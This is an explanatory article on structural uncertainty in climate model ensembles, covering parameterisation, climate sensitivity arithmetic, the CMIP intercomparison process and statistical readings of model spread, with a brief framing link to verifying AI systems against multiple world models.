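# Structural uncertainty and multi-model ensembles in climate projection, and what they suggest for checking AI systems against several world models

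## Why do climate models built on the same physics disagree?

A climate model is a computer program that simulates the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice by solving physical equations on a grid. Research centres around the world use these models to project how temperature and rainfall will change as greenhouse gases accumulate. All the models start from the same laws of conservation of energy, mass and momentum. Yet for the same rise in carbon dioxide, some project more than twice as much warming as others, and in some regions they differ on whether a change will be an increase or a decrease.

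Part of this disagreement is structural uncertainty, which comes from the choice of equations, processes and numerical methods. Adjusting one model's parameters cannot remove this uncertainty, and rerunning the model cannot expose it. Climate scientists therefore run the same experiment on many differently built models and collect the simulations in a multi-model ensemble. How much scientists can learn about the real climate from an ensemble depends first of all on why its models differ.

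### What the grid leaves out

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, stores one value for temperature, moisture, wind and so on in each box, and repeatedly computes how those values change over a short time step. At half an hour per step, simulating a century takes about 1.75 million steps. The boxes are large. ONR's *Uncertainty in Climate Change Projections* (2024), a literature review for Britain's nuclear regulator, gives a typical width for atmospheric boxes of about 250 km in models from the mid-2000s and 150 km in the next generation, with 30 to 40 vertical layers.

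Modellers already make different choices when they set up the grid. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla et al., 2026) describes grids that follow latitude and longitude and others that start from an icosahedron or a cube, with different numerical methods for solving the equations on them. Most of the difficulty, though, comes from processes that the equations on the grid cannot capture. A thunderstorm or a bank of cloud, for example, is far smaller than a 150 km grid box, but the model must still include its overall effect. Modellers supply that effect with a parameterisation, a simplified formula for a process too small or too poorly known to compute directly. Convection, clouds, radiation, airborne particles and turbulence near the ground all need one.

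Finer grids help to some extent. Some recent simulations use boxes small enough to compute convection directly, and comparing them with coarser runs gives a measure of the error the formula introduced. But nobody can yet run such grids for the whole globe over many decades. And for several key processes, as ONR notes, there are no known equations to replace the formula.

Low cloud over the ocean is the standard example of what hangs on these formulas. Sheets of stratocumulus off the coasts of California or Peru, often only a few hundred metres thick, reflect a great deal of sunlight. Their tops are nearly as warm as the sea below, so they do little to hold back the heat that the planet radiates to space. If warming breaks up the sheets, the ocean absorbs more sunlight and warms further. How much cloud a model loses depends on its formula for cloud cover. A simple one, of a kind that modellers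 have used for decades, starts from the relative humidity h averaged over a box and a threshold h₀ at which the first cloud appears:

C = 1 − √[(1 − h) / (1 − h₀)]

Here C is the cloudy fraction of the box. The threshold h₀ lies below 100% because moisture is uneven, so a box with an average humidity of 90% will contain some saturated patches. At that humidity, the box is 29% cloudy if h₀ is 0.8 and 42% cloudy if h₀ is 0.7.

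No instrument can measure h₀, because it represents the unevenness inside an imaginary box. Modellers choose such values by tuning, which means adjusting uncertain parameters so that the model better matches observations. They might, for instance, adjust them until the simulated planet reflects about as much sunlight as satellites record. Tuning brings models closer together on the present climate, but not necessarily on the future one. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* that a formula can make a model perform well merely by offsetting an error elsewhere in it. One model may reflect the right amount of sunlight with too much cloud that is too thin, and another with too little cloud that is too bright. Matching today's satellite records doesn't show how fast either model will lose cloud as the sea warms.

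The cloud feedback is the effect of such cloud changes on further warming. It has been the main source of the spread between models' climate sensitivities in every generation since 1979, according to *The Cloud Feedback Model Intercomparison Project (CFMIP) contribution to CMIP7*, a 2026 plan by Ceppi, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues for the next round of cloud experiments. Observations now strongly support a low-cloud feedback that amplifies warming, but the relative importance of its physical causes remains unclear, and models tend to make the stratocumulus part too weak.

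### From clouds to degrees

Some short arithmetic shows why a modest difference in clouds matters so much. A forcing is a change in the Earth's energy balance that comes from outside the climate system. Take the forcing F from a doubling of carbon dioxide as 3.9 watts per square metre (W/m²). The planet then absorbs more energy than it gives off, and it warms. As it warms it sheds more energy to space, by an amount λ for each degree. After a warming T, the imbalance N that remains is

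N = F − λT

and warming stops when N reaches zero, at T = F/λ. This final figure is the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS), the eventual global warming after carbon dioxide doubles.

With λ = 1.3 W/m² per degree, the ECS is 3.0 K (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). A second model that is identical except that it loses more low cloud has a λ of 0.8 and an ECS of 4.9 K. Lowering λ by 0.5 therefore adds 1.9 K, whereas raising it by 0.5, to 1.8, would subtract only 0.8 K. Because λ is in the denominator, a symmetric spread in feedbacks produces a skewed spread in warming, with a long tail toward high warming.

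Warming takes centuries to reach the full ECS because the deep ocean warms slowly. For planning over the next decades, the transient climate response (TCR) is often more useful. It is the warming at the moment carbon dioxide doubles after rising by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. The ocean is still absorbing heat at that point. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes up 0.7 W/m² for each degree of surface warming. Then T = F/(λ + 0.7), which gives 1.95 K for the first model and 2.6 K for the second. The gap between them is 0.65 K, compared with 1.9 K for ECS, so two models can stay fairly close for much of a century even if their eventual warming differs widely.

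The formula treats λ as a constant, but Ceppi and colleagues list evidence that it varies with time, the forcing agent, the starting climate and the geographical pattern of sea-surface warming. A single model can therefore have more than one ECS. In CESM2, an American model, the sensitivity that researchers infer from a quadrupling of carbon dioxide is nearly twice the one they infer from a doubling.

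### Four sources of uncertainty, three kinds of ensemble

Disagreement between models is only part of what makes a projection uncertain. Future emissions depend on what people do, so climate scientists run their models under several emissions scenarios, without assigning probabilities to them. The climate also fluctuates by itself, as in El Niño, and this internal variability can mask or reverse a long-term trend for a decade or so. The remaining two sources of uncertainty lie in the models. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about values such as h₀, while structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the formula containing h₀ is the right one. Another model might make cloud cover depend on how stable the air above the sea is, or carry cloud water forward from step to step as a separate quantity, and adjusting h₀ in the first model can't reproduce either structure.

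Abramowitz and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to limited knowledge or computing power, which research could reduce, from uncertainty due to the chaotic nature of the climate. Even a perfect model would produce a range of futures if it were run from slightly different starting states.

Climate scientists use different ensembles to study these sources of disagreement. In an initial-condition ensemble, they run one model many times with the same emissions and very slightly different starting states, so the spread comes only from internal variability. In a perturbed-parameter ensemble, they keep one model's code and vary its uncertain parameters. A multi-model ensemble combines simulations from differently built models, and it is the only one of the three that samples differences in model structure.

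The differences between models in a multi-model ensemble mix parameter uncertainty and structural uncertainty in unknown proportions, because each model has its own tuned parameter values. To separate the two, researchers would need a perturbed-parameter ensemble from each of several models. The main international archive lacks these, as Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020) explain in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*. That archive belongs to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), through which modelling centres run a common set of experiments. CMIP5 and CMIP6 are two of its numbered phases.

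### Varying the parameters of one model

Two experiments of the mid-2000s showed how much one model's results can vary when only its parameters change. In 2004 James Murphy and colleagues at Britain's Met Office took a single atmospheric model with a simplified ocean, chose 29 parameters on expert advice and changed them one at a time. They ran each of the resulting 53 versions for the present climate and for doubled carbon dioxide. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports a 5–95% range for ECS of 1.9 to 5.3 °C when all versions count as equally reliable, and 2.4 to 5.4 °C when the versions that better match the observed climate count for more. To get these ranges, Murphy's group calculated what millions of untried parameter combinations would have given, assuming that the effects of separate parameters add up, with a simple allowance for interactions.

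A year later, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues tested combinations of parameter values directly in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases*. Using volunteers' home computers allowed them to run 2,578 simulations with low, intermediate and high values of six parameters known to affect climate sensitivity. The resulting sensitivities ranged from below 2 K to above 11 K. In the formula above, with F at 3.9 W/m², a warming of 11 K needs a λ of only 0.35, compared with 1.95 for 2 K. When several parameters each lower λ, their combined effect on warming is far larger than the sum of their separate effects.

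Katzenberger and colleagues cite Eidhammer and colleagues' 2024 ensemble as a current example of this systematic exploration within one model.

Murphy's unweighted range includes the 2.0 to 5.1 °C that 15 models from different centres gave at the time, but this is weak evidence that a thorough search through the parameters of one good model would cover whatever the other models do. ECS is a single global number, and many different mechanisms can lower λ by the same amount. A version of one model that reaches 5 °C by losing subtropical low cloud would put the warming, and probably the rain, in different places from another model that gets there through changes in cloud over the Southern Ocean.

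A more basic objection is that every member of a perturbed-parameter ensemble has the same grid, list of processes and formulas. If the cloud formula omits the stability of the air, all 2,578 runs omit it, and researchers can't detect the omission from the spread of the results. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues described their range as a lower limit and said it could grow once researchers varied the structure too.

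### How much each source contributes

Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, put numbers on the sources. They took surface temperature from 15 models under three emissions scenarios, one run for each combination, 45 series in all. With a single run per combination they could not average out chance fluctuations. Instead they fitted a smooth curve, a fourth-order polynomial, to each series from 1950 to 2099. They counted the curve as the model's response to forcing and the wiggles around it as internal variability. Three variances follow:

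- V, for internal variability, is the variance of the wiggles, averaged over the models and constant in time.
- M, for model uncertainty, is the variance between the models' curves under one scenario, averaged over the three scenarios. It contains parameters and structure together.
- S, for scenario uncertainty, is the variance between the three scenarios' average curves.

The total is V + M + S, provided that the sources do not interact. (The calculation also gives more weight to models whose warming up to 2000 came close to the observed 0.25 K, which made little difference.)

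Internal variability stays constant while model and scenario uncertainty grow, so each source's share of the total uncertainty changes with lead time. For the first decade ahead, internal variability makes up 40 to 60% of the total in most regions. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest part almost everywhere, and it exceeds 70% at high latitudes, where models differ over the feedbacks that amplify polar warming. By the ninth decade, scenario uncertainty is the largest part over much of the globe, but model uncertainty is still larger at high latitudes. Averaging over the whole planet cancels many local fluctuations, so internal variability matters for longer in a projection for the British Isles than in one for the globe.

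Total uncertainty relative to the expected warming first falls, as the warming outgrows natural fluctuations, and later rises as the scenarios diverge. Hawkins and Sutton place the low point roughly 40 years ahead for the global mean and 65 years ahead for the British Isles. They considered each of their estimates a probable lower limit, and they stressed that they had measured the spread among models, which may differ from the models' actual error.

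The method's weakness is that it relies on a smooth polynomial curve. A natural swing that lasts several decades bends the curve, and the calculation then counts that swing as a difference between models. Lehner and colleagues could avoid the curve because seven large initial-condition ensembles, each with 16 to 100 runs, had become available. The average of a model's runs gives its response to forcing, and the scatter around that average gives its internal variability.

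The team also used these ensembles to test the older method. They treated the runs of a single model as if each came from a different model and then applied the polynomial, which should have given a model uncertainty of zero. For global temperature, the false model uncertainty peaked at about 10% of total uncertainty around 2020 and fell below 5% by 2040. For global rainfall, it peaked near 25%. For temperature over the British Isles, it peaked at 10 to 50%, depending on the model, and for monsoon rain in the Sahel it persisted through the century. The original partition therefore works well at the global scale but much less well at the regional scale people use for planning, where it exaggerates how much the models disagree.

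Models also differ in how much internal variability they produce. At the start of the century, its share of the uncertainty in global temperature differed by almost 50 percentage points between models. In some places, internal variability is still the main source of uncertainty at the end of the century, accounting for over 70% of the uncertainty in winter precipitation near Seattle, for example.

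Lehner and colleagues also applied the polynomial method to the two latest phases of CMIP. The table gives the shares for ten-year mean temperature, averaged over the maps. The share for internal variability is what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

| Decade | Model uncertainty, CMIP5 / CMIP6 | Scenario uncertainty, CMIP5 / CMIP6 | Internal variability, CMIP5 / CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
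| 2015–2024 | 14% / 40% | 31% / 2% | 55% / 58% |
| 2045–2054 | 26% / 65% | 65% / 26% | 9% / 9% |
| 2085–2094 | 24% / 45% | 74% / 54% | 2% / 1% |

At mid-century, scenarios account for most of the uncertainty in CMIP5, while differences between models account for most of it in CMIP6. Part of this change is real, because CMIP6 includes models with higher climate sensitivity and so has a wider spread. Part is an artifact of when the scenarios begin. CMIP5 simulations switch from observed forcing to scenarios after 2005 and CMIP6 simulations after 2014, so the CMIP5 scenarios have had nine more years to diverge. For rainfall, scenarios matter little in most places throughout the century, and differences between models are already becoming the main source of uncertainty in the tropics by the fourth decade. A figure such as "models account for 65% of the uncertainty" therefore depends on the variable,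 the region, the date and which models were available.

Proposals to verify AI systems also rely on models of the world, which would predict the effects of a system's outputs. Some proposals would use several such models.

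## How does a model intercomparison project work, and what does its ensemble contain?

In a model intercomparison project, the participating groups agree to run the same experiments and release their output for others to study. If two centres instead ran different emissions through different models, nobody could tell how much of the difference in warming came from the models. Durack, Taylor and colleagues recount in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* that before such projects existed, a group usually shared its output only with close collaborators.

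### One round, step by step

A round starts with specialist teams compiling data on the external influences on climate, including greenhouse gases, sunlight, volcanic particles, air pollution, ozone and land use. CMIP recommends that all centres use the same files. The historical files for CMIP7, the current phase, run from 1850 to the end of 2021. Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) set out the CMIP7 experiments in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*.

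Each centre tunes its model and runs it until the simulated climate has nearly settled. It then starts a control run, with the forcing held at pre-industrial levels. Because the forcing is constant, any fluctuation in this run is internal variability, and any slow trend is drift left over from the settling. The centre starts its other experiments from points along the control run, and researchers subtract the control from them to obtain the response to forcing.

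In one of these experiments, the centre abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide and holds it there. This is not a plausible future, but it produces a large, clear signal. F is now constant in the equation N = F − λT from the previous section. If researchers plot each year's energy imbalance N against its warming T, the points fall roughly along a straight line that starts at F, drops by λ for each degree and reaches zero at the final warming. For example, if a model has an F of 7.8 W/m², twice the 3.9 for a single doubling, and a λ of 1.3, its line reaches zero at 6.0 K. Half of that, 3.0 K, serves as its ECS. Researchers can thus estimate the eventual warming without simulating thousands of years. The line bends if λ changes during the run, which is one reason CMIP7 recommends running this experiment for 300 years, up from 150 in earlier phases.

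Models also disagree about F. To measure it separately, centres run the atmosphere alone and hold the sea surface at its pre-industrial temperature. T then stays close to zero, so λT almost vanishes and the remaining imbalance is the forcing. A model with an F of 3.9 and a λ of 1.3 has the same ECS, 3.0 K, as one with an F of 3.3 and a λ of 1.1, and these runs show that the two differ in forcing and feedback.

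The remaining core experiments separate other parts of the problem:

- The 1% run, with its gradual rise in carbon dioxide, gives the TCR.
- In the AMIP run, observed sea temperatures and sea ice replace the simulated ocean. If rain still falls in the wrong place, the fault lies in the atmosphere or land part of the model. If the error appears only with the ocean attached, it comes from the ocean or from the exchange between the two.
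- In the historical run, all known forcings act together from 1850 on, and researchers compare the result with observations. Centres can add runs with greenhouse gases alone, airborne particles alone or natural forcings alone, which show how much each contributed to the simulated change.

Scenario runs continue from the end of the historical run, usually to 2100. The emissions come from models of the economy, energy and land use, and a dedicated team adjusts them to join smoothly onto the historical data. The CMIP7 scenarios range from high to low levels of climate change (van Vuuren and Ziehn, 2026). Every centre that runs the high scenario uses the same version of it, so differences in the results can't come from different guesses about future policy.

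The centres then convert their output to common variable names, units and file formats. CMIP7 starts from a list of 132 basic variables. Files must pass an automatic check before they enter the archive, a network of linked data servers called the Earth System Grid Federation. Anyone can download them, so an outside researcher can compare how 30 models simulate the monsoon without contacting 30 groups. Durack and colleagues note that most of the analysis now takes place outside the centres that built the models.

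### From AMIP to CMIP6

In the late 1980s, a project called FANGIO imposed the same change in sea surface temperature on 19 versions of atmospheric models. Its organisers concluded that cloud feedbacks were the main reason the models' climate sensitivities differed. The Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP) followed around 1990 with 27 versions, which all simulated the years 1979 to 1988 using observed sea temperatures. It gave many of the groups their first chance to run their model for more than a year. CMIP added the ocean in the mid-1990s. The table uses figures from Durack and colleagues.

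| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 GB | a common run of the atmosphere alone |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 GB | models with a full ocean, control runs |
| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | about 500 GB | carbon dioxide rising by 1% a year |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39 TB | twentieth-century and scenario runs, open data |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1,500 TB | abrupt quadrupling, models with a carbon cycle |
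| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16,000 TB | 22 specialist sub-projects |

(There was no official CMIP4. The name circulated informally for a batch of extra runs, and the organisers then skipped to five to match the IPCC's fifth report.)

The number of models has also grown, though it is harder to count. Katzenberger and colleagues report that an early probabilistic study in 2001 used 17 models with a full ocean, and they count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes now available through CMIP. Dunne and colleagues give an official count of over 100 for CMIP6 alone. The totals presumably differ because only one of them counts versions of the same model separately.

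### An ensemble of opportunity

Climate scientists call the result an ensemble of opportunity because it consists of whatever models the centres were able and willing to contribute, and nobody chose them as a set. Some contributors are large institutes with decades of experience, while others, according to Katzenberger and colleagues, are newer groups with enough computing power to run an adapted version of an existing model. National funders, each with its own priorities, pay for most of this work.

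The centres also decide how much to contribute. In CMIP6 they had to run the core experiments but could choose all, some or none of the sub-projects, so the set of models differs between experiments. A centre can submit one historical run or dozens. A simple average over every run in the archive would therefore give the most weight to the centres that had the computer time to submit the most runs.

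Many centres submit several versions of one model, usually because the versions serve different purposes. One may include the carbon cycle, another may have a finer grid, and a third may use less computing time so that the centre can run many experiments. These versions share much of their code, as do some models from different centres, so the ensemble contains fewer independent models than the number of entries suggests.

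To draw a representative sample of climate models, a statistician would need a list of all defensible ones, with every reasonable combination of grid, numerical method, formulas and tuned values, including formulas that nobody has thought of yet. No such list exists, and a centre takes years to build a single model. Centres also generally try to build a good model rather than one that fills a gap left by the others.

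While planning CMIP7, its organisers considered selecting models in advance. Dunne and colleagues give the reasons for doing so: computing time and staff are limited, many models belong to a few families, and some CMIP6 models had warmed faster than the observed record. The organisers decided against it, mainly because nobody knows how a new model will respond until it has run the experiments. A model's family is a poor guide to its response. The American model CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2-LM have very similar atmospheric components, yet CESM2 had one of the highest climate sensitivities in CMIP6, at 5.2 K, and NorESM2-LM one of the lowest, at 2.5 K. Extra detail does not guarantee quality either. The only CMIP6 model that represented soil microbes explicitly was among the most biased in its soil carbon. Rankings also depend on the performance measure used, and the more measures researchers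 combine, the less the models differ in overall score.

This is a strong case against choosing the best models beforehand. It counts less against asking centres to build or tune models that differ in some chosen respect, which a designed sample would need. Dunne and colleagues take a small step towards this by suggesting that centres look for gaps in the ensemble, such as a range of sensitivity to airborne particles that no model covers, and contribute simulations to fill them. They also expect that fast machine-learned imitations of climate models may make structured ensembles more practical in later phases.

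### What changes in CMIP7

CMIP6 put a heavy load on modelling centres, which received requests from many sub-projects at once and hurried to finish everything in time for the IPCC report. CMIP7 therefore requires less work on a fixed schedule. Its compulsory part is the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate), which consists of the core experiments described above. The DECK now includes the historical run, which CMIP6 required separately, and the fixed-sea forcing runs, which CMIP6 only encouraged.

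The Assessment Fast Track comes next. It is a set of optional experiments likely to be needed for the next IPCC assessment and by the groups that turn global projections into regional ones. CMIP says it cannot set a definitive timeline for these experiments until governments agree on one for the IPCC report. Other sub-projects can proceed at their own pace. Centres that run scenarios should start with the high and very low ones, so that both ends of the range are available first.

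A bigger scientific change is that CMIP7 encourages centres to supply their models with carbon dioxide emissions and let the models calculate how much carbon the land and ocean absorb. In most earlier projections, every model received the same concentration of the gas in the air. Supplying emissions is closer to the decisions that governments make, but models that receive identical emissions end up with different concentrations. In CMIP6, runs of this kind ranged from 15 parts per million below the observed 2014 concentration to 20 above it. Differences in warming can then come from the carbon cycle as well as from the response to carbon dioxide. The quadrupling and 1% runs still prescribe the concentration, so researchers can separate the two.

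The other main addition is the Rapid Evaluation Framework, open software that compares each model's output with observations when the data reach the archive. A survey of 47 modellers and data users helped to set its priorities, which include sea surface temperature, sea ice, soil carbon and the effect of clouds on radiation. *Fresh Eyes on CMIP Model Biases*, a review by Brown, Bischof and colleagues, lists these priorities and describes errors that have persisted across several phases of CMIP. For example, simulated sea surfaces are too warm in the southeast Pacific and southeast Atlantic, partly because the models misrepresent the cloud cover there. Researchers can follow such errors from one generation of models to the next because the core experiments have stayed much the same.

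CMIP7 results are only beginning to appear. In a November 2025 survey, around 14 centres said they intended to deliver control, historical, high and very low runs by 1 July 2026, according to the *2026-02-12 update* (2026) from input4MIPs, the service that distributes the input data. But the last inputs for the high and very low scenarios arrived only in April. That month, Dunne (2026) reported in *Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) and WCRP-ESMO Infrastructure Panel (WIP)* that the first CMIP7 simulations had started. In May, Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* that they expected more than 30 centres to take part, and recommended that the centres publish most of their data by the end of the year.

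The archive opened to CMIP7 data in early June. The CGIAR Climate Data Hub's *What's next* (2026) reported that output from an Australian model, ACCESS-ESM1.6, was already coming in. At a seminar on 16 November, part of EERIE's *All things CMIP7* (2026) programme, three researchers from Britain and Germany presented results from data that centres had submitted or were about to submit, including sea surface temperature trends from a new Met Office model. These are early results, and as of December 2026 CMIP6 remains the latest phase with a full ensemble.

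### Errors that every model receives

Identical inputs let researchers trace differences in results to the models, but a mistake in those inputs can affect the whole ensemble. CMIP7 has already had several such mistakes. In February 2026 CMIP (2026) told centres that the historical ozone data did not join up properly with the pre-industrial data. The corrected version contained about 10% more ozone, and CMIP recommended that centres using the earlier files repeat their historical runs if they could. In April it announced that the emissions files for the high and very low scenarios had contained no emissions from burning vegetation. Centres that had used those files had to rerun the scenarios.

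A member of the research community found the ozone problem by inspecting the files. The spread of the models would have been a poor way to find it, because models that read the same wrong number can still agree. Differences in structure offer some protection, since a model that calculates its own ozone doesn't read the faulty file and its results could in principle stand out from the rest. The more direct test is to run one model with both versions of the input and compare the results, and CMIP asked to hear from any centre that had done this for ozone.

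That test needs a second version of the input, and some inputs don't have a good one. Most climate models do not calculate the fresh water that melting ice sheets add to the Southern Ocean. Dunne and colleagues wanted to supply it as a common input, but the candidate datasets could not be validated in time. The omission may matter because observed trends in sea surface temperature in the Southern Ocean and the tropical Pacific lie at the edge of or outside the range that CMIP6 models simulate, and meltwater is one proposed explanation.

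Nobody can predict volcanic eruptions, so the scenario files return volcanic particles to a constant average level over nine years and then hold them there. A real century would have quiet decades and perhaps a few large eruptions, each followed by a year or two of cooling. None of the standard projections includes a large eruption, however many models take part.

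## Can the spread of the models be read as a probability?

One way to get a probability from a set of climate models is to calculate the fraction that project an event. If 14 of 17 models project drier summers in a region, this method gives drying a probability of 82%. Räisänen and Palmer (2001) used this method in *A probability and decision-model analysis of a multi-model ensemble*. They took 17 CMIP2 models run with gradually rising carbon dioxide and weighted the models equally. At every grid point, they calculated the fraction that simulated a given event, such as a warming of at least 1 °C by the time carbon dioxide doubled, or a fall in precipitation of 10% or more. Tebaldi and Knutti (2007), in *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections*, credit them with the first probabilistic treatment of multi-model climate projections.

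Räisänen and Palmer wanted probabilities because decision-makers can use them. If a water company can spend 20 to avoid a loss of 100, it should spend the money once the loss is more than 20% likely. If three of 17 models show the damaging event and the company treats that share as the probability, it gets 18% and doesn't spend the money, which is the wrong decision if the real probability is 25%.

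Nobody can check such a probability against a future that has not happened, so Räisänen and Palmer treated each model in turn as the real climate and used the others to forecast it. This is called a perfect-model test. One of their measures was the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 82% scores 0.03 if the event happens and 0.68 if it doesn't. The forecasts did better for temperature than for precipitation, and better near the doubling than earlier, when the signal was weaker. IPCC's *The Multi-Model Ensemble Approach* (2007) cites the test as also showing that the hypothetical costs of climate events were lower for a user who acted on these probabilities than for one who relied on a single model.

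These scores are an upper estimate of the forecasts' quality, as Räisänen and Palmer pointed out. The stand-in for reality was another climate model with a similar grid and formulas. The real climate may differ from all 17 models in a way that they don't differ from each other.

### What the count assumes

Räisänen (2006) gives two conditions for an ensemble to be a plausible sample of the climate changes that could follow from a given scenario. The differences between the models must cover the uncertainty about how climate processes work, and the models' internal variability must be about as large as the real climate's.

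Even then, 17 models is a small sample. If they were random draws from all the models a competent group could defend, a standard 95% interval for the true share showing drying would run from about 59% to 94%. Rare outcomes are even harder to estimate. Räisänen had at most 21 models, and an outcome with a 5% chance would be absent from 21 random draws about a third of the time. He used resampling to enlarge the sample, but resampling can't add a model that nobody has built. The other common remedy is to fit a smooth curve to the results. *Probability Distributions of CO2-induced Global Warming* (Räisänen, 2005) fits two curves to the TCR of 20 models. A normal curve gives a 5–95% range of 1.0 to 2.4 °C, and a lognormal curve gives 1.1 to 2.5 °C. The choice of curve makes little difference there, but both curves assume that the 20 models are a fair sample.

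The spread can't be read directly as a probability, because the archive is an ensemble of opportunity, made up of whichever runs modelling centres contributed. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* (Knutti, Furrer and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from CMIP3. The spread of projected warming should grow roughly in step with the warming itself, yet the two lower emissions scenarios appeared to have a wider range in 2100 than the high one, because fewer models had run the high scenario. When Knutti and colleagues kept only the models that had run all three, the ranges for the lower scenarios shrank considerably. They also think the ensemble is probably too narrow, because most centres submit only their best guess.

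### Three ways to relate the models to reality

To turn a spread into a probability, a statistician has to assume how the real climate relates to the models. Statisticians use three such assumptions, which give very different answers. Here Y is the real value of some quantity, Xⱼ is its value in model j, and X̄ is the average over N models.

**Truth plus error.** Each model equals the truth plus an independent error:

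Xⱼ = Y + eⱼ

If the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of σ, the typical error of X̄ is σ/√N. The models are then like repeated measurements of a table with an imperfect ruler, and averaging enough of them would give the exact answer. Several Bayesian methods from the 2000s make this assumption. Tebaldi and Knutti describe one in which the models scatter around the true present and future climates, each with its own precision, and the estimate is an average that favours the more precise models. Knutti and colleagues show that with methods of this kind, the range of projected warming narrows roughly as 1/√N, so a user with 21 models appears to know much more than one with four.

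Such methods can be defended on the grounds that they estimate the models' shared central tendency, and adding models does make that estimate more precise. But a planner needs to know about the climate itself, and the models' central tendency matches it only if the models scatter around the truth.

**One distribution.** Here the real climate is just one more draw from the distribution that produced the models:

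Xⱼ = M + Rⱼ and Y = M + R₀

M is the centre of the distribution, and all the R terms are independent with the same standard deviation σ. This reading is common in weather forecasting. James Annan and Julia Hargreaves proposed it for CMIP3 in 2010, and in *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (2011) they call the models and the truth "statistically indistinguishable". The typical error of the mean of N models is σ√(1 + 1/N). It falls from 1.41σ for one model towards σ as N grows, because averaging the models removes their departures from M but not reality's.

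Every model's error, Xⱼ − Y, contains the same R₀, so under this reading the errors of two models should have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models have nothing in common, as Abramowitz and colleagues note. This is also the reading that allows the count of 14 in 17 to be treated as a probability, as far as 17 draws allow.

Internal variability gives some support to reading the spread as a probability, since even a perfect model would have its own sequence of warm and cold years. The reading is harder to accept for errors in the models' formulas. Williamson and Sansom (2019), in *How are emergent constraints quantifying uncertainty and what do they leave behind?*, explain the assumption behind it in terms of exchangeability. Quantities are exchangeable for someone whose expectations about them would stay the same if their labels were swapped. Treating the real climate as exchangeable with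 the models means assuming that no real process is systematically missing from them. Anyone who can name a missing process that affects the result has to give up this assumption. One candidate is meltwater in the Southern Ocean, which most models leave out.

**Discrepancy.** The remaining option keeps the models exchangeable with one another but gives reality a departure of its own:

Xⱼ = M + Rⱼ and Y = M + U

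M now stands for a "representative" model, and U is the discrepancy between it and the real climate. This is the framework of Rougier, Goldstein and House (2010), in *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles*. The variance of the error of the mean is

Var(Y − X̄) = Var(U) + Var(R)/N

The second term disappears as models are added, but the first stays. The other two readings are special cases of the formula, with Var(U) set to zero for truth plus error and to Var(R) for one distribution. *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles* (Rougier, Goldstein and House, 2013), the published version, treats the real system as "coexchangeable" with the models, which means roughly that it has the same statistical relation to each of them. The analysis uses only means and variances, because scientists rarely have well-founded views about anything finer.

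The models do have to be exchangeable with each other. Two versions of one model don't meet this requirement because they resemble each other more than either resembles the rest, so Rougier and colleagues apply the framework to a chosen subset. Chandler's framework in *Exploiting strength, discounting weakness* (2013) instead weights each model according to its strengths and weaknesses, together with observations and prior knowledge. Both frameworks start from the premise that all the available models are imperfect and that together they do not cover every choice a modeller could make.

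### A worked example

Suppose each model has an individual error of 0.4 K in some projected warming. This is realistic because a normal curve with Räisänen's range for the TCR has a standard deviation of about 0.43 K. Suppose also that all the models share an error with a typical size of 0.3 K, though nobody knows its actual value or sign. The table gives the typical error of the mean under each reading.

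| Models averaged | Truth plus error | Discrepancy of 0.3 K | One distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 K | 0.50 K | 0.57 K |
| 5 | 0.18 K | 0.35 K | 0.44 K |
| 10 | 0.13 K | 0.33 K | 0.42 K |
| 30 | 0.07 K | 0.31 K | 0.41 K |
| no limit | 0 | 0.30 K | 0.40 K |

In the middle column, the first five models cut the error by 0.15 K, and the next 25 cut it by only 0.04 K. The error never falls below 0.30 K. Assuming independent errors would give an uncertainty of 0.07 K for the mean of 30 models, less than a quarter of the actual figure.

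An error shared by all 30 models cannot be detected from the spread. It shifts their projections in the same direction without changing the distances between them, so the spread is 0.4 K whether the shared error is 0.3 K or 3 K.

The same arithmetic shows how far the probability of an event can be from the 82% of models that project it. Suppose the event is a warming above some threshold, and the models follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 0.4 K. Then 82% of the curve lies above the threshold if the mean of the 17 models exceeds it by 0.37 K. The same model results give different probabilities depending on how the models relate to reality. If reality comes from the same distribution as the models, the probability of the event is 82%. If the models are truth plus independent error, their mean is accurate to 0.1 K and the probability is over 99.9%. A discrepancy of 0.3 K gives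 88%, and one of 0.8 K gives 68%.

### Does the mean converge on the observations?

We can choose between these readings by testing them on the present climate, where the truth is known. Knutti and colleagues compared 22 CMIP3 models with surface temperatures for 1980 to 1999 from ERA40, a reconstruction made by feeding past observations into a weather model. They averaged random subsets of models, computed the error of each average at every point on the map, and combined these errors into one typical value for each subset size.

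As models were added, the error of their mean levelled off at more than half the error of a single model. It would have fallen towards zero if each model were the truth plus an independent error. Most of the improvement came from the first five models, and there was hardly any after ten. With all 22, the error was two to three times what it would have been if the models' errors were independent. Averaging also reduced large errors less than small ones, which suggests that many models get the same processes badly wrong.

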